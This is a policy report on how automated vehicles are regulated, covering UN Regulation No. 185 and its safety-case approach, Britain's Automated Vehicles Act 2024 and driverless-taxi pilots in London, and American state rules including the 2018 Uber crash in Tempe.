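Finally, the taxi needs a data recorder that is protected against tampering. Investigators must be able to read its data through an electronic interface, in a standard format, and the manufacturer must supply whatever they need to interpret it. Because the taxi has no human driver, its records matter mainly for showing how the system performed and for checking the safety case's claims against a real crash.

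### Arguments in place of fixed tests

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the new rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Regulation No. 157 already required an audit, but it also set numerical requirements. For example, a car must avoid a pedestrian in plain view at up to 60 km/h. According to Sidley, the draft of the new rule said instead that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and that the system must try to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. The draft set no speed or distance for either duty.

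Regulation No. 157 covers motorways that ban pedestrians and cyclists, where a fairly short list of situations accounts for most of the danger. A city street has children, delivery vans, roadworks and people walking their dogs, in too many combinations for a test list to cover. A maker that knows the list can also tune its software to it. A taxi that passed a braking test in March may be running different code by June, and an authority can hardly repeat every test after every update. It can more easily check that the company has a sound procedure for updates and monitor how the vehicles perform on the road.

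Fixed numbers can also be wrong. When the EU was preparing its 2022 rules for driverless vehicles, the European Transport Safety Council objected in its *Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems (ADS)* that the collision tests used average walking and cycling speeds as maximums. A car could therefore have passed without being able to avoid people who walk or cycle faster than average. Under a safety case, the maker has to justify the speeds it assumes, and an authority can reject a bad assumption without waiting for governments to amend the rule.

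It is hard to decide how safe a self-driving system must be. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* summarises the general standard as requiring a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Regulation No. 157 uses much the same phrase, but it also defines two such drivers numerically for situations when another car cuts in. The new rule leaves the maker to explain what the phrase means for its vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for the official guidance, under which makers could use a model driver, a list of good behaviours or some combination, and no approach would be presumed better.

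The choice could matter a good deal to the pedestrian in the dark coat. Suppose she steps out 25 m in front of the taxi, which is doing 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. Regulation No. 157 has figures that allow a rough calculation, although they were meant for motorways. Its cut-in formula assumes that an automated system reacts in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². On those figures the taxi stops in

13.9 × 0.35 + 13.9²/(2 × 6) = 21 m

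and misses her. The regulation's model of a careful human who can only brake takes longer to react and needs about 33 m. He hits her at nearly 40 km/h.

A maker that measures its taxi against this model driver could therefore argue that hitting her is acceptable, and that she caused the collision by stepping out. An authority could answer that the taxi had to avoid the collision because it was able to. Or it could ask why the taxi was driving at 50 km/h beside a row of parked cars at night, which a really careful driver might not do. These are all reasonable readings of the text, and they lead to taxis of quite different quality.

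Researchers have started to measure competent driving, for instance by having expert assessors rate people's driving and then identifying what the good drivers have in common. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes one such method and concludes that the method would need "a significant scaling up" before it could supply numerical criteria for the many situations and driving cultures across Europe.

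It is also unclear whether approval authorities can assess safety cases properly. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to do so in the depth the rule calls for. The Alliance opposes government review before sale, so it has a reason to call regulators incapable, but it is probably right that few of them have many experts in simulation or machine learning. The rule does require approval authorities to be competent. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether this requirement also covered authorities that receive another country's approval, and the British representative replied that it covered only those that grant one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This is sensible, since otherwise every small country would need its own team of specialists, but it means that many countries will have to admit vehicles whose safety cases they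 couldn't evaluate themselves.

Guidance should narrow the differences between authorities, but it will arrive late. In May 2026 some countries wanted to finish it early, while others replied that changing the timetable could jeopardise their national consultations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In September GRVA sent the guidance on for possible adoption in March 2027, about two months after the first authorities should be able to grant approvals. The drafting group has also listed a review of the mutual recognition provisions as later work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

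GlobalAutoRegs reports that Britain and the European Commission want other UN vehicle rules to allow simulation as an alternative to physical tests, using Regulation No. 185 as the model. The qualifications authorities would need for this are still unsettled.

### "Not a compromise on safety"

Richard Damm, who chairs GRVA, told AFP that the big car markets had all joined without weakening the safety requirements: "This regulation is not a compromise on safety." Sidley, on the other hand, points out that the draft set no objective, quantitative performance requirements. (The text isn't completely free of figures. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* lists a late edit to an annex table that contains a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s².)

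Damm has a fair case about the duties. The general standard is about as strict as the one in Regulation No. 157, and the new rule adds a full safety case and much more reporting. Vague duties also don't always favour carmakers. American carmakers were among those asking for measurable requirements, partly because they worried about lawsuits. An absolute ban on causing collisions would help an injured person's lawyer, as would the thousands of pages of internal safety analysis that a court could order a company to hand over.

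But how much safety these duties produce will depend on what authorities accept, and none has granted an approval yet. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, calls the rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation of this technology".

The missing numbers also make any later decline in safety standards harder to detect. When WP.29 raised the speed limit in Regulation No. 157, anyone could compare the old and new texts and find that the duty to avoid pedestrians stopped at 60 km/h. If an authority begins to accept weaker safety cases under Regulation No. 185, the text will not change, and the evidence will be in confidential files. The AAMVA (2026), which represents the American officials who register vehicles and license drivers, asked for independent outside review and public summaries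 of safety cases in any American version, which would partly address the problem.

### How rivals came to write one rule

WP.29 began its programme on automated driving in 2015, according to AUTOCRYPT. Its 2019 framework document set out safety principles for Level 3 and above, and divided the work between two groups. One group worked out what an automated vehicle must be able to do, and the other worked out how to check that it can. A single drafting group later combined their work.

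In June 2024 WP.29 adopted guidelines on requirements and test methods, which then went into the draft, according to All About Industries' *UN Releases Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles*. The same month, UN officials predicted internationally agreed rules by mid-2026 (The Star's *UN*, 2024), and they met that date.

In May 2026 GRVA's experts found that the drafting group had left out the agreed content of one of its own working papers, and they had to restore it. They also considered a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to count animals as road users. The draft already listed animal behaviours that a system may encounter, in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts wondered whether the new definition would require a car to respond to insects. GRVA postponed the question until July.

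The session reports are mostly thanks and congratulations, so one has to infer what each big market wanted from other evidence. Japan had already given up its purely national standard for Level 3 because other countries did not recognise approvals under it. Co-chairing the drafting group gave it early influence over the rule its exporters would have to meet. The EU had its own rules for driverless vehicles from 2022, which, like the UN text, used the ideas of unreasonable risk and a competent, careful driver. The UN text made the EU's approach international, so European makers can build on work they have already done.

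The American government wanted foreign markets for American systems, and it needed a text that could work without type approval. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which supported adoption despite its many complaints, hoped the rule might eventually lead to some reciprocity between the countries of the two treaties. It also warned that fragmented rules could give an advantage to jurisdictions that move faster. According to Sidley, the transport department had described its recent work on automated vehicles as part of "a race with China to out-innovate".

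China sought and gained a large role in the drafting. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports China's industry ministry as saying that the country led the drafting of the core contents, supplied test data and submitted dozens of technical proposals. This is the ministry's own account in a state news agency, and Japan's co-chair might describe the drafting differently. Guichard, interviewed in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), spoke more cautiously of a "significant and constructive" role. China is a vice-chair of GRVA, so it clearly had influence.

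Carmakers everywhere feared developing a vehicle for one market and finding another closed to it. The safety case helped governments agree because it suits both systems of regulation, since a European authority can assess it before sale and an American maker could in principle prepare one and certify its own vehicle. OICA, the global federation of carmakers, welcomed the result as a bridge between the two treaties but also wanted further harmonisation of the rules on using automated driving systems.

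It also helped that the United States and China gave up very little by joining. Together they had about 8,000 driverless taxis at the end of 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by CTV News. These two countries have the big fleets, but they joined under the treaty that binds its members least. The countries that must accept each other's approvals have few driverless vehicles. An American or Chinese company that wants to sell in those countries will need an approval under Regulation No. 185, but it does not have to choose the strictest authority.

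A common rule can also discourage governments from setting a higher standard. The British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) cited the UN standard as one reason not to do so.

### What the American vote binds the United States to do

The United States took on a duty to consider the Global Technical Regulation when it voted for it. NHTSA, the federal regulator, described the procedure in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Each country is expected to start a process to bring some or all of the text into its own rules, and if it concludes that it can't, it must send WP.29 written reasons. Nothing changes for a company testing taxis in Texas until that process produces a rule. The 1998 Agreement also lets countries set stricter requirements than the common text. Sidley thought the United States would "almost certainly" not copy the Global Technical Regulation into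 its regulations.

American law would make that hard even for a willing government. A federal safety standard must be objective, so that a maker can test its own vehicle and know whether it complies. "Competent and careful" doesn't meet that requirement, and neither does a duty to present a convincing argument. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation suggested that the safety case might fit better in a separate regulation on documents and reporting. It also argued that NHTSA has no legal power to approve safety cases before sale. If so, Congress would have to decide whether to grant that power. The state officials in AAMVA, by contrast, wanted makers to submit their safety cases for approval in advance.

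NHTSA has chosen a different route for now. In March 2026 it began work on its own performance requirements for automated driving systems, which it expects to turn into one or more federal standards, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). These standards would have to include objective test procedures. The United States may therefore vote for an international rule with hardly any fixed tests and later write a domestic rule made up of such tests. NHTSA may not finish the domestic rule, since it noted in 2025 that the data, methods and metrics for such standards did not yet exist.

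### China's national standard

China is moving faster to put the text into law. In January 2026 its representative told GRVA that China was basing a national regulation on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. After the vote, the industry ministry confirmed that it was speeding up mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4. The standards will also strengthen user training and information requirements to prevent misuse.

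China is adding its detailed requirements to the UN text, and its duties on training and information are also extra. Detail alone doesn't make a rule stricter. A requirement to stop for a dummy at 50 km/h might be easier to meet than a general duty not to cause collisions, if it replaced that duty. But a government trying to win the race with the United States by being lenient could have adopted the UN wording unchanged and told its officials to scrutinise makers lightly.

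The national standard also lets China control access to its own market. A German taxi approved under Regulation No. 185 will still have to satisfy the Chinese authorities before it can be sold in China, but countries that apply the Regulation will not check the design of a Chinese taxi again if it has the same approval.

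## Britain: early announcements and the law that followed

On 28 April 2021 the British government announced that self-driving cars might be on the country's roads by the end of that year. It was referring to cars with automated lane keeping, a motorway system covered by UN Regulation No. 157, which had come into force three months earlier. No such car arrived in 2021, and at the start of May 2026 the government had still not listed any car that British drivers may use without monitoring it. Meanwhile, Parliament passed a detailed law on automated driving, and the government then found a way to allow driverless services before most of that law took effect.

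### The announcement of 2021

The Department for Transport's *Government paves the way for self-driving vehicles on UK roads* (2021) said that a car with automated lane keeping could legally count as self-driving if it had British type approval and there was no evidence to challenge its ability to drive itself. The car would drive itself only on motorways, at up to 37 mph (60 km/h), the UN's original limit.

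The department gave safety and economic reasons, saying that human error contributed to more than 85% of accidents and that connected and self-driving technology could create about 38,000 jobs in an industry worth £42 billion by 2035. The minister, Rachel Maclean, spoke of securing Britain's place as a "global science superpower". The carmakers' trade body, SMMT, predicted that automated driving could save 3,900 lives and prevent 47,000 serious accidents within ten years.

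These figures covered all kinds of automated driving, but the announcement concerned only a system for slow traffic on motorways, where few people die. Software would also not necessarily have avoided every crash that human error contributed to. The department was still repeating the economic forecast in June 2026, promising billions of pounds by 2035 and citing estimates from 2020.

Thatcham Research, a vehicle research centre that works closely with insurers, and the Association of British Insurers objected the same day. Their statement appears in Automotive World's *Government urged to take caution in paving the way for automated driving* (2021). Thatcham's Matthew Avery argued that lane keeping systems "are not automated", because they rely on the driver to take back control, and that giving them the label would add to a confusion that had already killed people. The two organisations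 wanted four conditions met first:

- The car can change lanes to avoid an accident, and the law lets it.
- It can find a safe place at the side of the road instead of stopping in a live lane.
- It recognises British road signs, and an independent organisation has confirmed this.
- After an incident, a neutral server makes data available to show whether the driver or the car was in charge.

The government relied on the definition in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, under which a car is driving itself if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. A driver who is reading her email and waiting for a transition demand is doing neither. On this definition the insurers were wrong, because Regulation No. 157 requires the car to handle emergencies and to stop by itself if she never responds to the demand. But the definition doesn't settle whether the car does these things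 well enough on a British motorway, which most of the four conditions were about.

Later rules partly met the conditions. The amended UN rule requires faster cars to be able to reach a safer place, though a car limited to traffic jams may still stop in its lane. British officials now look for evidence that a car can follow British traffic rules. They also want to know how to download its records, but this falls well short of a neutral server.

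### What the label changes

Suppose a car driving itself in a traffic jam hits the car in front, injuring both drivers. If the law treats the system as driver assistance, the driver of the rear car is probably at fault. Her compulsory insurance pays for the other driver's injuries but not for her own.

If the car is on the official list under the 2018 Act, the insurer must compensate both drivers. It can then try to recover the money from the maker or anyone else responsible. Neither driver has to prove that the software was defective, which would be slow and expensive. But the insurer can limit what it pays an owner who tampered with the software or knowingly failed to install a critical safety update. A driver gets nothing for her own injuries if she was wholly to blame because she carelessly let the car drive itself where it shouldn't have.

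The label therefore determines who pays first, so insurers had a commercial reason to want the government to use it sparingly. This helps explain why they cared so much about the wording, though it doesn't make their safety objections wrong.

Under a section added to the Highway Code in 2022, the driver of a listed car need not watch the road while the car drives itself, and may use its built-in screen but not a handheld phone. However, the Code is official guidance on the law, and full immunity from prosecution came only with later legislation.

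The Department for Transport's official list, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), still had no vehicles on it at the start of May 2026, so nobody had yet benefited from the law. Almost eight years had passed since the 2018 Act, a much longer wait than Germany's.

### Reviewing a car that another country has approved

Britain must accept a German approval under Regulation No. 157, but a driver in Britain may stop watching the road only if the car is on the list. This gives Britain a chance to examine the German file.

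The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), which grants British type approvals, does the looking. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* starts from a presumption in the maker's favour, that a car approved for use in the United Kingdom should qualify for the list. The agency then checks several things:

- The approval includes the United Kingdom in the system's operational design domain.
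- The file contains adequate evidence that the car can comply with British traffic rules, and that the maker has validated the system sufficiently in Great Britain.
- Nothing in the file conflicts with the agency's own interpretation of the Regulation.
- The maker has explained how to read the data recorder and how long it keeps its data.
- If the maker plans to add the function to existing cars by software update, it has a way to get the owner's consent and to remind the owner to tell the insurer.

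The check on interpretation matters most for competition between approval authorities. Suppose a foreign authority accepted a way of detecting drowsy drivers that Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency considers too weak. Britain couldn't reject the approval, but it could decline to list the car as self-driving. People could still buy the car, but they would have to watch the road. Germany's 2017 law likewise put its condition on the driver's rights instead of on the car. A maker gains less from seeking out a lenient authority if each country where it wants to sell can withhold permission for drivers to stop watching the road, since that permission makes the system worth buying.

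The agency describes its review as "without prejudice" to mutual recognition. A maker might reply that an approval is little use if drivers can't use the function it covers, and that Britain would be complying with the agreement only formally. The list is empty, so that argument has had no public test. Since the agency expects cars with a suitable approval to pass, the empty list also suggests that no maker has yet brought one through the review.

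### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The 2018 Act dealt with insurance and left most of criminal law unchanged. The government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, official bodies that recommend legal reforms, to review the rest. In January 2022 they proposed making a company legally responsible for how a car drives while its self-driving system is on. The person in the driver's seat would have a new status, "user-in-charge", with fewer duties than a driver. The commissions also proposed a national permit scheme for driverless passenger services and a ban on marketing driver assistance as self-driving. Parliament adopted the main proposals in May 2024.

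Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally in the places and circumstances for which its maker intends it. "Autonomously" has a strict meaning. Equipment must control the vehicle, and no individual may be monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". "Safely" just means to "an acceptably safe standard", which leaves the difficult part to a statement of safety principles that the Secretary of State for Transport has to write. That statement must aim at two results:

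- Authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".
- Roads in Great Britain will be safer than they would have been without these vehicles.

The first is nearly the same as the general standard in the UN rules, with the adjectives in the opposite order. The second goes further, because a fleet of taxis might match a careful driver on every trip and still make the roads more dangerous, for instance by attracting people who would otherwise have taken the train. But that requirement will be hard to apply until there is a fleet to measure, and the government has some freedom in deciding what would have happened without self-driving cars.

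Authorising vehicles is the act's main power, and the Secretary of State can't use it until both Houses of Parliament have approved the first statement. A minister who wants to be first must therefore wait for Parliament to vote on how safe the vehicles should be.

Each authorised vehicle must have a company behind it, called the authorised self-driving entity, usually the carmaker or the software developer. The company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. It must ensure that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test, even if a software update makes the car worse three years after the sale. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's agreement, and can do so over a single traffic infraction. A company that withholds safety information from the authorities or gives them false information commits a crime, and a more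 serious one if somebody then dies or is seriously injured. For journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must also detect problems and respond to them.

In return, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how the car drives while the system is on. If the car runs a red light, for example, she commits no offence. She must still be fit to drive, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance and the car's condition.

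The act is clearer than German law about what happens in the seconds after a transition demand. German drivers must take over "without delay", so a court has to decide how long is too long. The British act gives the user a defined transition period, during which the car must continue to drive safely and legally. The period must be long enough for the user to prepare to take over, and the car must give a further signal when it ends. The user then loses immunity even if she has not taken the wheel, although the car must still deal safely with her failure to respond. The act sets no minimum number of seconds, but it requires that users with disabilities be able to perceive the demand, which neither the German list of 2017 nor a time limit alone would ensure.

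The act creates two marketing offences. The first applies to businesses that use certain reserved terms to promote an unauthorised vehicle. The second covers marketing that is likely to make people think a vehicle can drive itself when it can't. Of the act's provisions, these come closest to addressing Thatcham's fear that loose language would lead drivers to trust their cars too much. Marketing a driver assistance system as "Full Self-Driving", as Tesla did until 2026, is an obvious candidate for prosecution.

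The government expects to bring the act's main provisions into force in late 2027. It published draft safety principles on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. The Department for Transport promised "a higher standard than the average human driver" when it announced the consultation in *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). This is weaker than the act's wording, because a system could be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. Parliament will vote on the text of the principles, so its wording matters far more than that of the press release.

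### Driverless pilots under a draft UN rule

In June 2025 the government decided to bring commercial pilots forward by a year, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads*. It couldn't yet authorise vehicles under the 2024 Act, so it put together another route from two older laws and one part of the new one. A company that wants to run driverless taxis in England needs three things in addition to ordinary vehicle approval and registration:

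1. A vehicle special order under the Road Traffic Act 1988, which exempts the taxi from rules it can't obey. The expected example is a regulation of 1986 against leaving a motor vehicle unattended.
2. A place on the 2018 Act's list of self-driving vehicles.
3. A permit for an automated passenger service under the 2024 Act, which replaces the taxi and private hire rules that assume a driver.

The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) sets out how officials will assess applications. The department published this guidance on 31 March 2026, almost three months before WP.29 adopted UN Regulation No. 185, and based the assessment on the draft regulation.

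| What the applicant must show | Part of the draft UN rule that informs the assessment |
|---|---|
| The system can do all the driving, safely and lawfully, with nobody monitoring it | Section 6.1 |
| Users can interact with the system safely | Section 6.2 |
| The vehicle records data on how safely the system performs | Section 6.3.1 |
| The company has a safety management system | Section 7.1 |
| Its simulations are suitable for their purpose | Section 7.2 |
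| It has a structured and valid safety case | Section 7.3 |
| It will report safety-relevant incidents | Annex 3 |

Officials first audit the company's procedures, which includes checking whether its simulations are credible. They then assess the safety case and run their own spot tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The UN rule makes these tests optional, so the British procedure is slightly more demanding in this respect.

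The guidance also covers how the service is run, which vehicle rules mostly leave out. Control room staff may advise the vehicle but not drive it. The operator must have insurance, maintenance procedures and an incident plan, including instructions for firefighters on getting into the vehicle and stopping it from moving. The operator must notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a reportable incident and send a fuller report within 30 days.

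Formally, the earlier date didn't lower the technical standard, because a pilot vehicle must meet the same general standard as under the UN rule. But it did remove a safeguard, since pilots can begin before Parliament has voted on the safety principles. The guidance also isn't legally binding, and an applicant may propose a different form of assessment if it explains why the alternative is equivalent. The minister has discretion over whether to grant the special order, and one who badly wanted Britain to be first in Europe could use that discretion leniently.

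Some features of the pilot scheme limit its consequences. According to Jones Day, pilot permits should last no more than 12 to 18 months, compared with up to five years once the whole act is in force. The government can attach conditions to the special order and revoke it if the operator breaks them. Officials also doubt that vehicles without a driver's seat or manual controls could get ordinary approval yet, which in practice restricts the early pilots to adapted versions of normal cars.

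Ministers were open about wanting to attract companies. When Waymo (2025) announced plans for a driverless service in London, the Transport Secretary was "delighted" that it would come under the pilot scheme. Applications to the scheme opened on 22 May 2026. SMMT's chief executive credited the government with making Britain a leading European market in the Department for Transport's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026). He also put the value of automated passenger services at £3.7 billion a year by 2040.

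### London's taxis with a driver on board

A driverless taxi service also needs local consent, which in London comes from Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London* (Stonham, 2026) reported in April that the government was speeding up its permit scheme while TfL warned that no automated vehicle met its standards for carrying paying passengers. TfL's commissioner, Andy Lord, gave the London Assembly a similar assessment, according to TaxiPoint's *No autonomous vehicles currently meet TfL taxi and private hire licensing standards*.

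Then in August TfL approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial by Uber and Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software. A licensed private hire driver would be at the wheel, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026), so the approval was less of a reversal than it sounds.

Uber and Wayve's supervised service in London opened on 3 September 2026 with 12 cars, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers (Kersley, 2026, *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*). Customers who order certain ordinary Uber rides may be matched with one of these cars at no extra cost, and can switch to a conventional car before it arrives (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). A driver in each car watches the road and can steer or brake if something goes wrong.

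Wayve (2026) called these trips "supervised autonomous rides", which is a contradiction under the 2024 Act because a car isn't travelling autonomously if somebody is monitoring it in order to intervene. The driver is also legally responsible throughout the journey. For people on the street, the service is much closer to Level 2 driver assistance than to a driverless taxi in Phoenix.

*Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) says the driver is there because TfL licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, which must by law have one. This is true but doesn't explain why the companies chose that licence. The pilot scheme doesn't accept any service that needs a safety driver while the system is on. Wayve therefore had to show that its cars could drive without one or use the older licence, and in May it was already discussing the launch of a "supervised passenger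 service" that year. Kersley lists technical problems and infighting at TfL among the causes of the delay. Anonymous sources had earlier blamed only TfL, for not producing the guidance that companies needed.

Popa reported on 4 September that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process. Uber's head of autonomous mobility told the Associated Press that the process was "still playing out" (*Uber and Wayve debut robotaxi service in London*, 2026). By 15 October, none of the three prospective operators (Waymo, Wayve with Uber, and Lyft's Freenow with the Chinese company Baidu) had submitted a formal application, according to Wright's *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* (2026). The pilot scheme had therefore not yet put any vehicle on the official list. Wright adds that Keir Starmer's government had been enthusiastic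 about driverless taxis, while Andy Burnham's team seemed uneasy about the pace.

The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, published in October 2026, found considerable uncertainty about many of the claimed benefits. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived there, questioned the operators' safety claims in his evidence to the committee. Its members also doubted that results from American cities would apply to London's complicated streets. In a YouGov survey for the committee, 42% of Londoners opposed introducing driverless taxis and 29% supported it.

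The committee wants TfL, rather than the government, to have the power to grant permits. In a June 2026 letter, *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, Connick (2026) defended the national scheme on the government's behalf, arguing that it applies the same safety standards across Great Britain and puts the expertise in one place, as the Law Commissions had recommended. These are good reasons to assess the driving system nationally, since few councils could evaluate a safety case, but weaker reasons to keep TfL out of decisions about how many taxis may operate and where.

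At present TfL can consent or refuse, but it can't attach conditions to the permit. Christine Calderato, its strategy director, told the committee that TfL would have "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". TfL can still bargain before it consents, and in October it was drafting guidance for applicants, but it isn't clear how it would enforce any promises it obtained. Because it can't tighten the terms later, TfL has a reason to withhold consent for longer. Its veto also covers only passenger services. Lord confirmed in *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis* that a company could apply to run driverless grocery deliveries without TfL's approval, even though the vans would share the streets with the same cyclists.

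On 3 December 2026, the London Assembly called on the mayor and TfL to study how public transport could lead the use of autonomous vehicle technology (*Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026).

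## American states: competition without approval before sale

In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, so states have no approval to review, whereas British officials review a foreign approval before they let drivers look away from the road. Any checking before a self-driving car reaches American roads happens under state law, and each state decides how much to do. States also compete openly for self-driving car companies, so if light rules weaken safety anywhere, the effect should be visible in the United States.

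### Federal rules for cars, state rules for driving

States license drivers, register vehicles, and write traffic and insurance law, while the federal regulator, NHTSA, sets vehicle standards and oversees recalls. A state can't set its own headlight standard, because a federal one exists. But there is still no federal standard for automated driving systems, so states have had room to add their own conditions.

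This division works badly for cars still being tested. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, explained why in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It may be unclear whether the computer or the person is controlling a test car, and therefore whether the car's safety is a federal or a state matter. A state can license the person in the seat without learning anything about the software.

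NHTSA's 2017 guidance listed 12 safety topics and invited companies to submit a self-assessment, which the agency neither required nor approved. By June 2019, 29 states had some policy on automated vehicles that covered testing, and 21 had no rules on testing.

The table compares four states. The Arizona and California columns mainly describe the rules the NTSB reviewed in 2019, and the Texas column describes the rules in force since 28 May 2026.

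| | Nevada | Arizona | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | State registration for test cars; the maker's own certificate for cars it sells | None if a person is in the car; a written statement if not | Separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public use | Authorisation for commercial driverless services, granted on written statements |
| Data | Sensor data from the 30 seconds before a crash; crash reports during tests | Ordinary crash reports | Crash reports, and yearly counts of how often a person or the system ended automated driving | A recording device in the vehicle; ordinary crash reports |
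| Insurance | $5 million for tests | As for other vehicles | $5 million | As for other vehicles of the same type and use |
| Power to suspend | Yes, for test cars | Yes | Yes, at once if the state finds an unreasonable risk | After notice and time to fix the problem |

Nevada, the first state to legislate, set fairly demanding rules. California's 2012 law copied Nevada's requirement to keep 30 seconds of sensor data, and Nevada later matched California's $5 million insurance requirement for tests. The two states seem to have been learning from each other more than undercutting each other.

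States that require the least can still have clearer rules on some points than stricter states. In 2017 Texas made the owner of the driving system responsible for traffic offences. California's police had no proper way to cite a car with nobody in it until July 2026, when a new law let them send the company a notice.

### Uber leaves San Francisco

On 14 December 2016 the taxi company Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, with an employee behind the wheel. It had not applied for California's testing permit, which 20 other companies held. The permit cost only $150, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Halts San Francisco Driverless Cars As DMV Revokes Test Fleet Registration*. But permit holders had to report crashes and the occasions when a driver intervened (Carrier Management, 2016), and those reports were public.

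Uber argued that it needed no permit because its cars couldn't drive continuously by themselves, although it advertised them as self-driving. After a week of talks, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) moved to revoke the registrations of all 16 cars. It also offered to help Uber get a permit quickly, according to The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016). Uber declined the offer, and on 22 December it sent the cars to Arizona by truck.

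Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had spent two days on social media urging Uber to come to his state. Galvan's *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* (2016) quotes him as saying, "California may not want you, but we do." He called California's rules "over-regulation" and said he was welcoming Uber for the sake of economic development. Within California, Sacramento's mayor, Darrell Steinberg, invited the company to test in his city instead, according to CalWatchdog's *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles* (2016).

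This was certainly competition for a company, but it's harder to show that it changed any state's rules. Ducey had signed Arizona's executive order on testing in August 2015, sixteen months before Uber's quarrel with California. California kept its permit requirement, and in March 2017, after resisting it for three months, Uber applied for the permit and got it.

Arizona gained business. By March 2018 Uber had about half of its 200 self-driving cars and hundreds of staff in the state, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Arizona governor suspends Uber's ability to test self-driving cars*. Uber's centre in Tempe, a city next to Phoenix, employed 254 people to sit in the cars and watch the road.

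A second episode looks more like a race. On 1 March 2018, Governor Ducey of Arizona signed a new order on cars with nobody inside, days after California had approved its own rules for testing them. The Next Web's *States are competing to get autonomous vehicles on the road* (2018) called this an "interstate arms race", but allowed that the timing might be a coincidence. Fortune (2018) described the order as allowing cars without a person behind the wheel. But on the NTSB's reading, the 2015 order already allowed them, provided that somebody inside or outside the car could direct it if necessary. The new order required companies to state in writing that the car met federal standards, could reach a safe stop if its system failed, and was registered and insured. The state had no process for checking the statement, and companies could send it up to 60 days after starting. Arizona may have wanted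 publicity, but it also added a small requirement.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber Volvo in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car had been travelling at 72 km/h (45 mph) and hit her at 63 km/h.

The system had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, when she was about 107 m ahead, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber's software at the time didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, the situation exceeded the limits Uber had set for automatic braking. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe, and relied on the human operator to do that.

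She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. At 72 km/h, or 20 m/s, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² stops in

20 × 1.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 63 m.

These figures are rough, but they leave more than 40 m to spare. The NTSB likewise concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

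The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Its findings on Uber explain why nobody else was there to compensate for her:

- Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking were off whenever Uber's system was driving.
- In the autumn of 2017 Uber had gone from two people in each car to one, which let it run more cars.
- Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Over ten months Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule.
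- Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no safety manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road tests.

The investigators also listed as factors that Herzberg had crossed in front of the car while impaired by methamphetamine, and that Arizona's transport department had exercised "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing". The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, but prosecutors did not charge Uber.

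### What Arizona's light rules contributed

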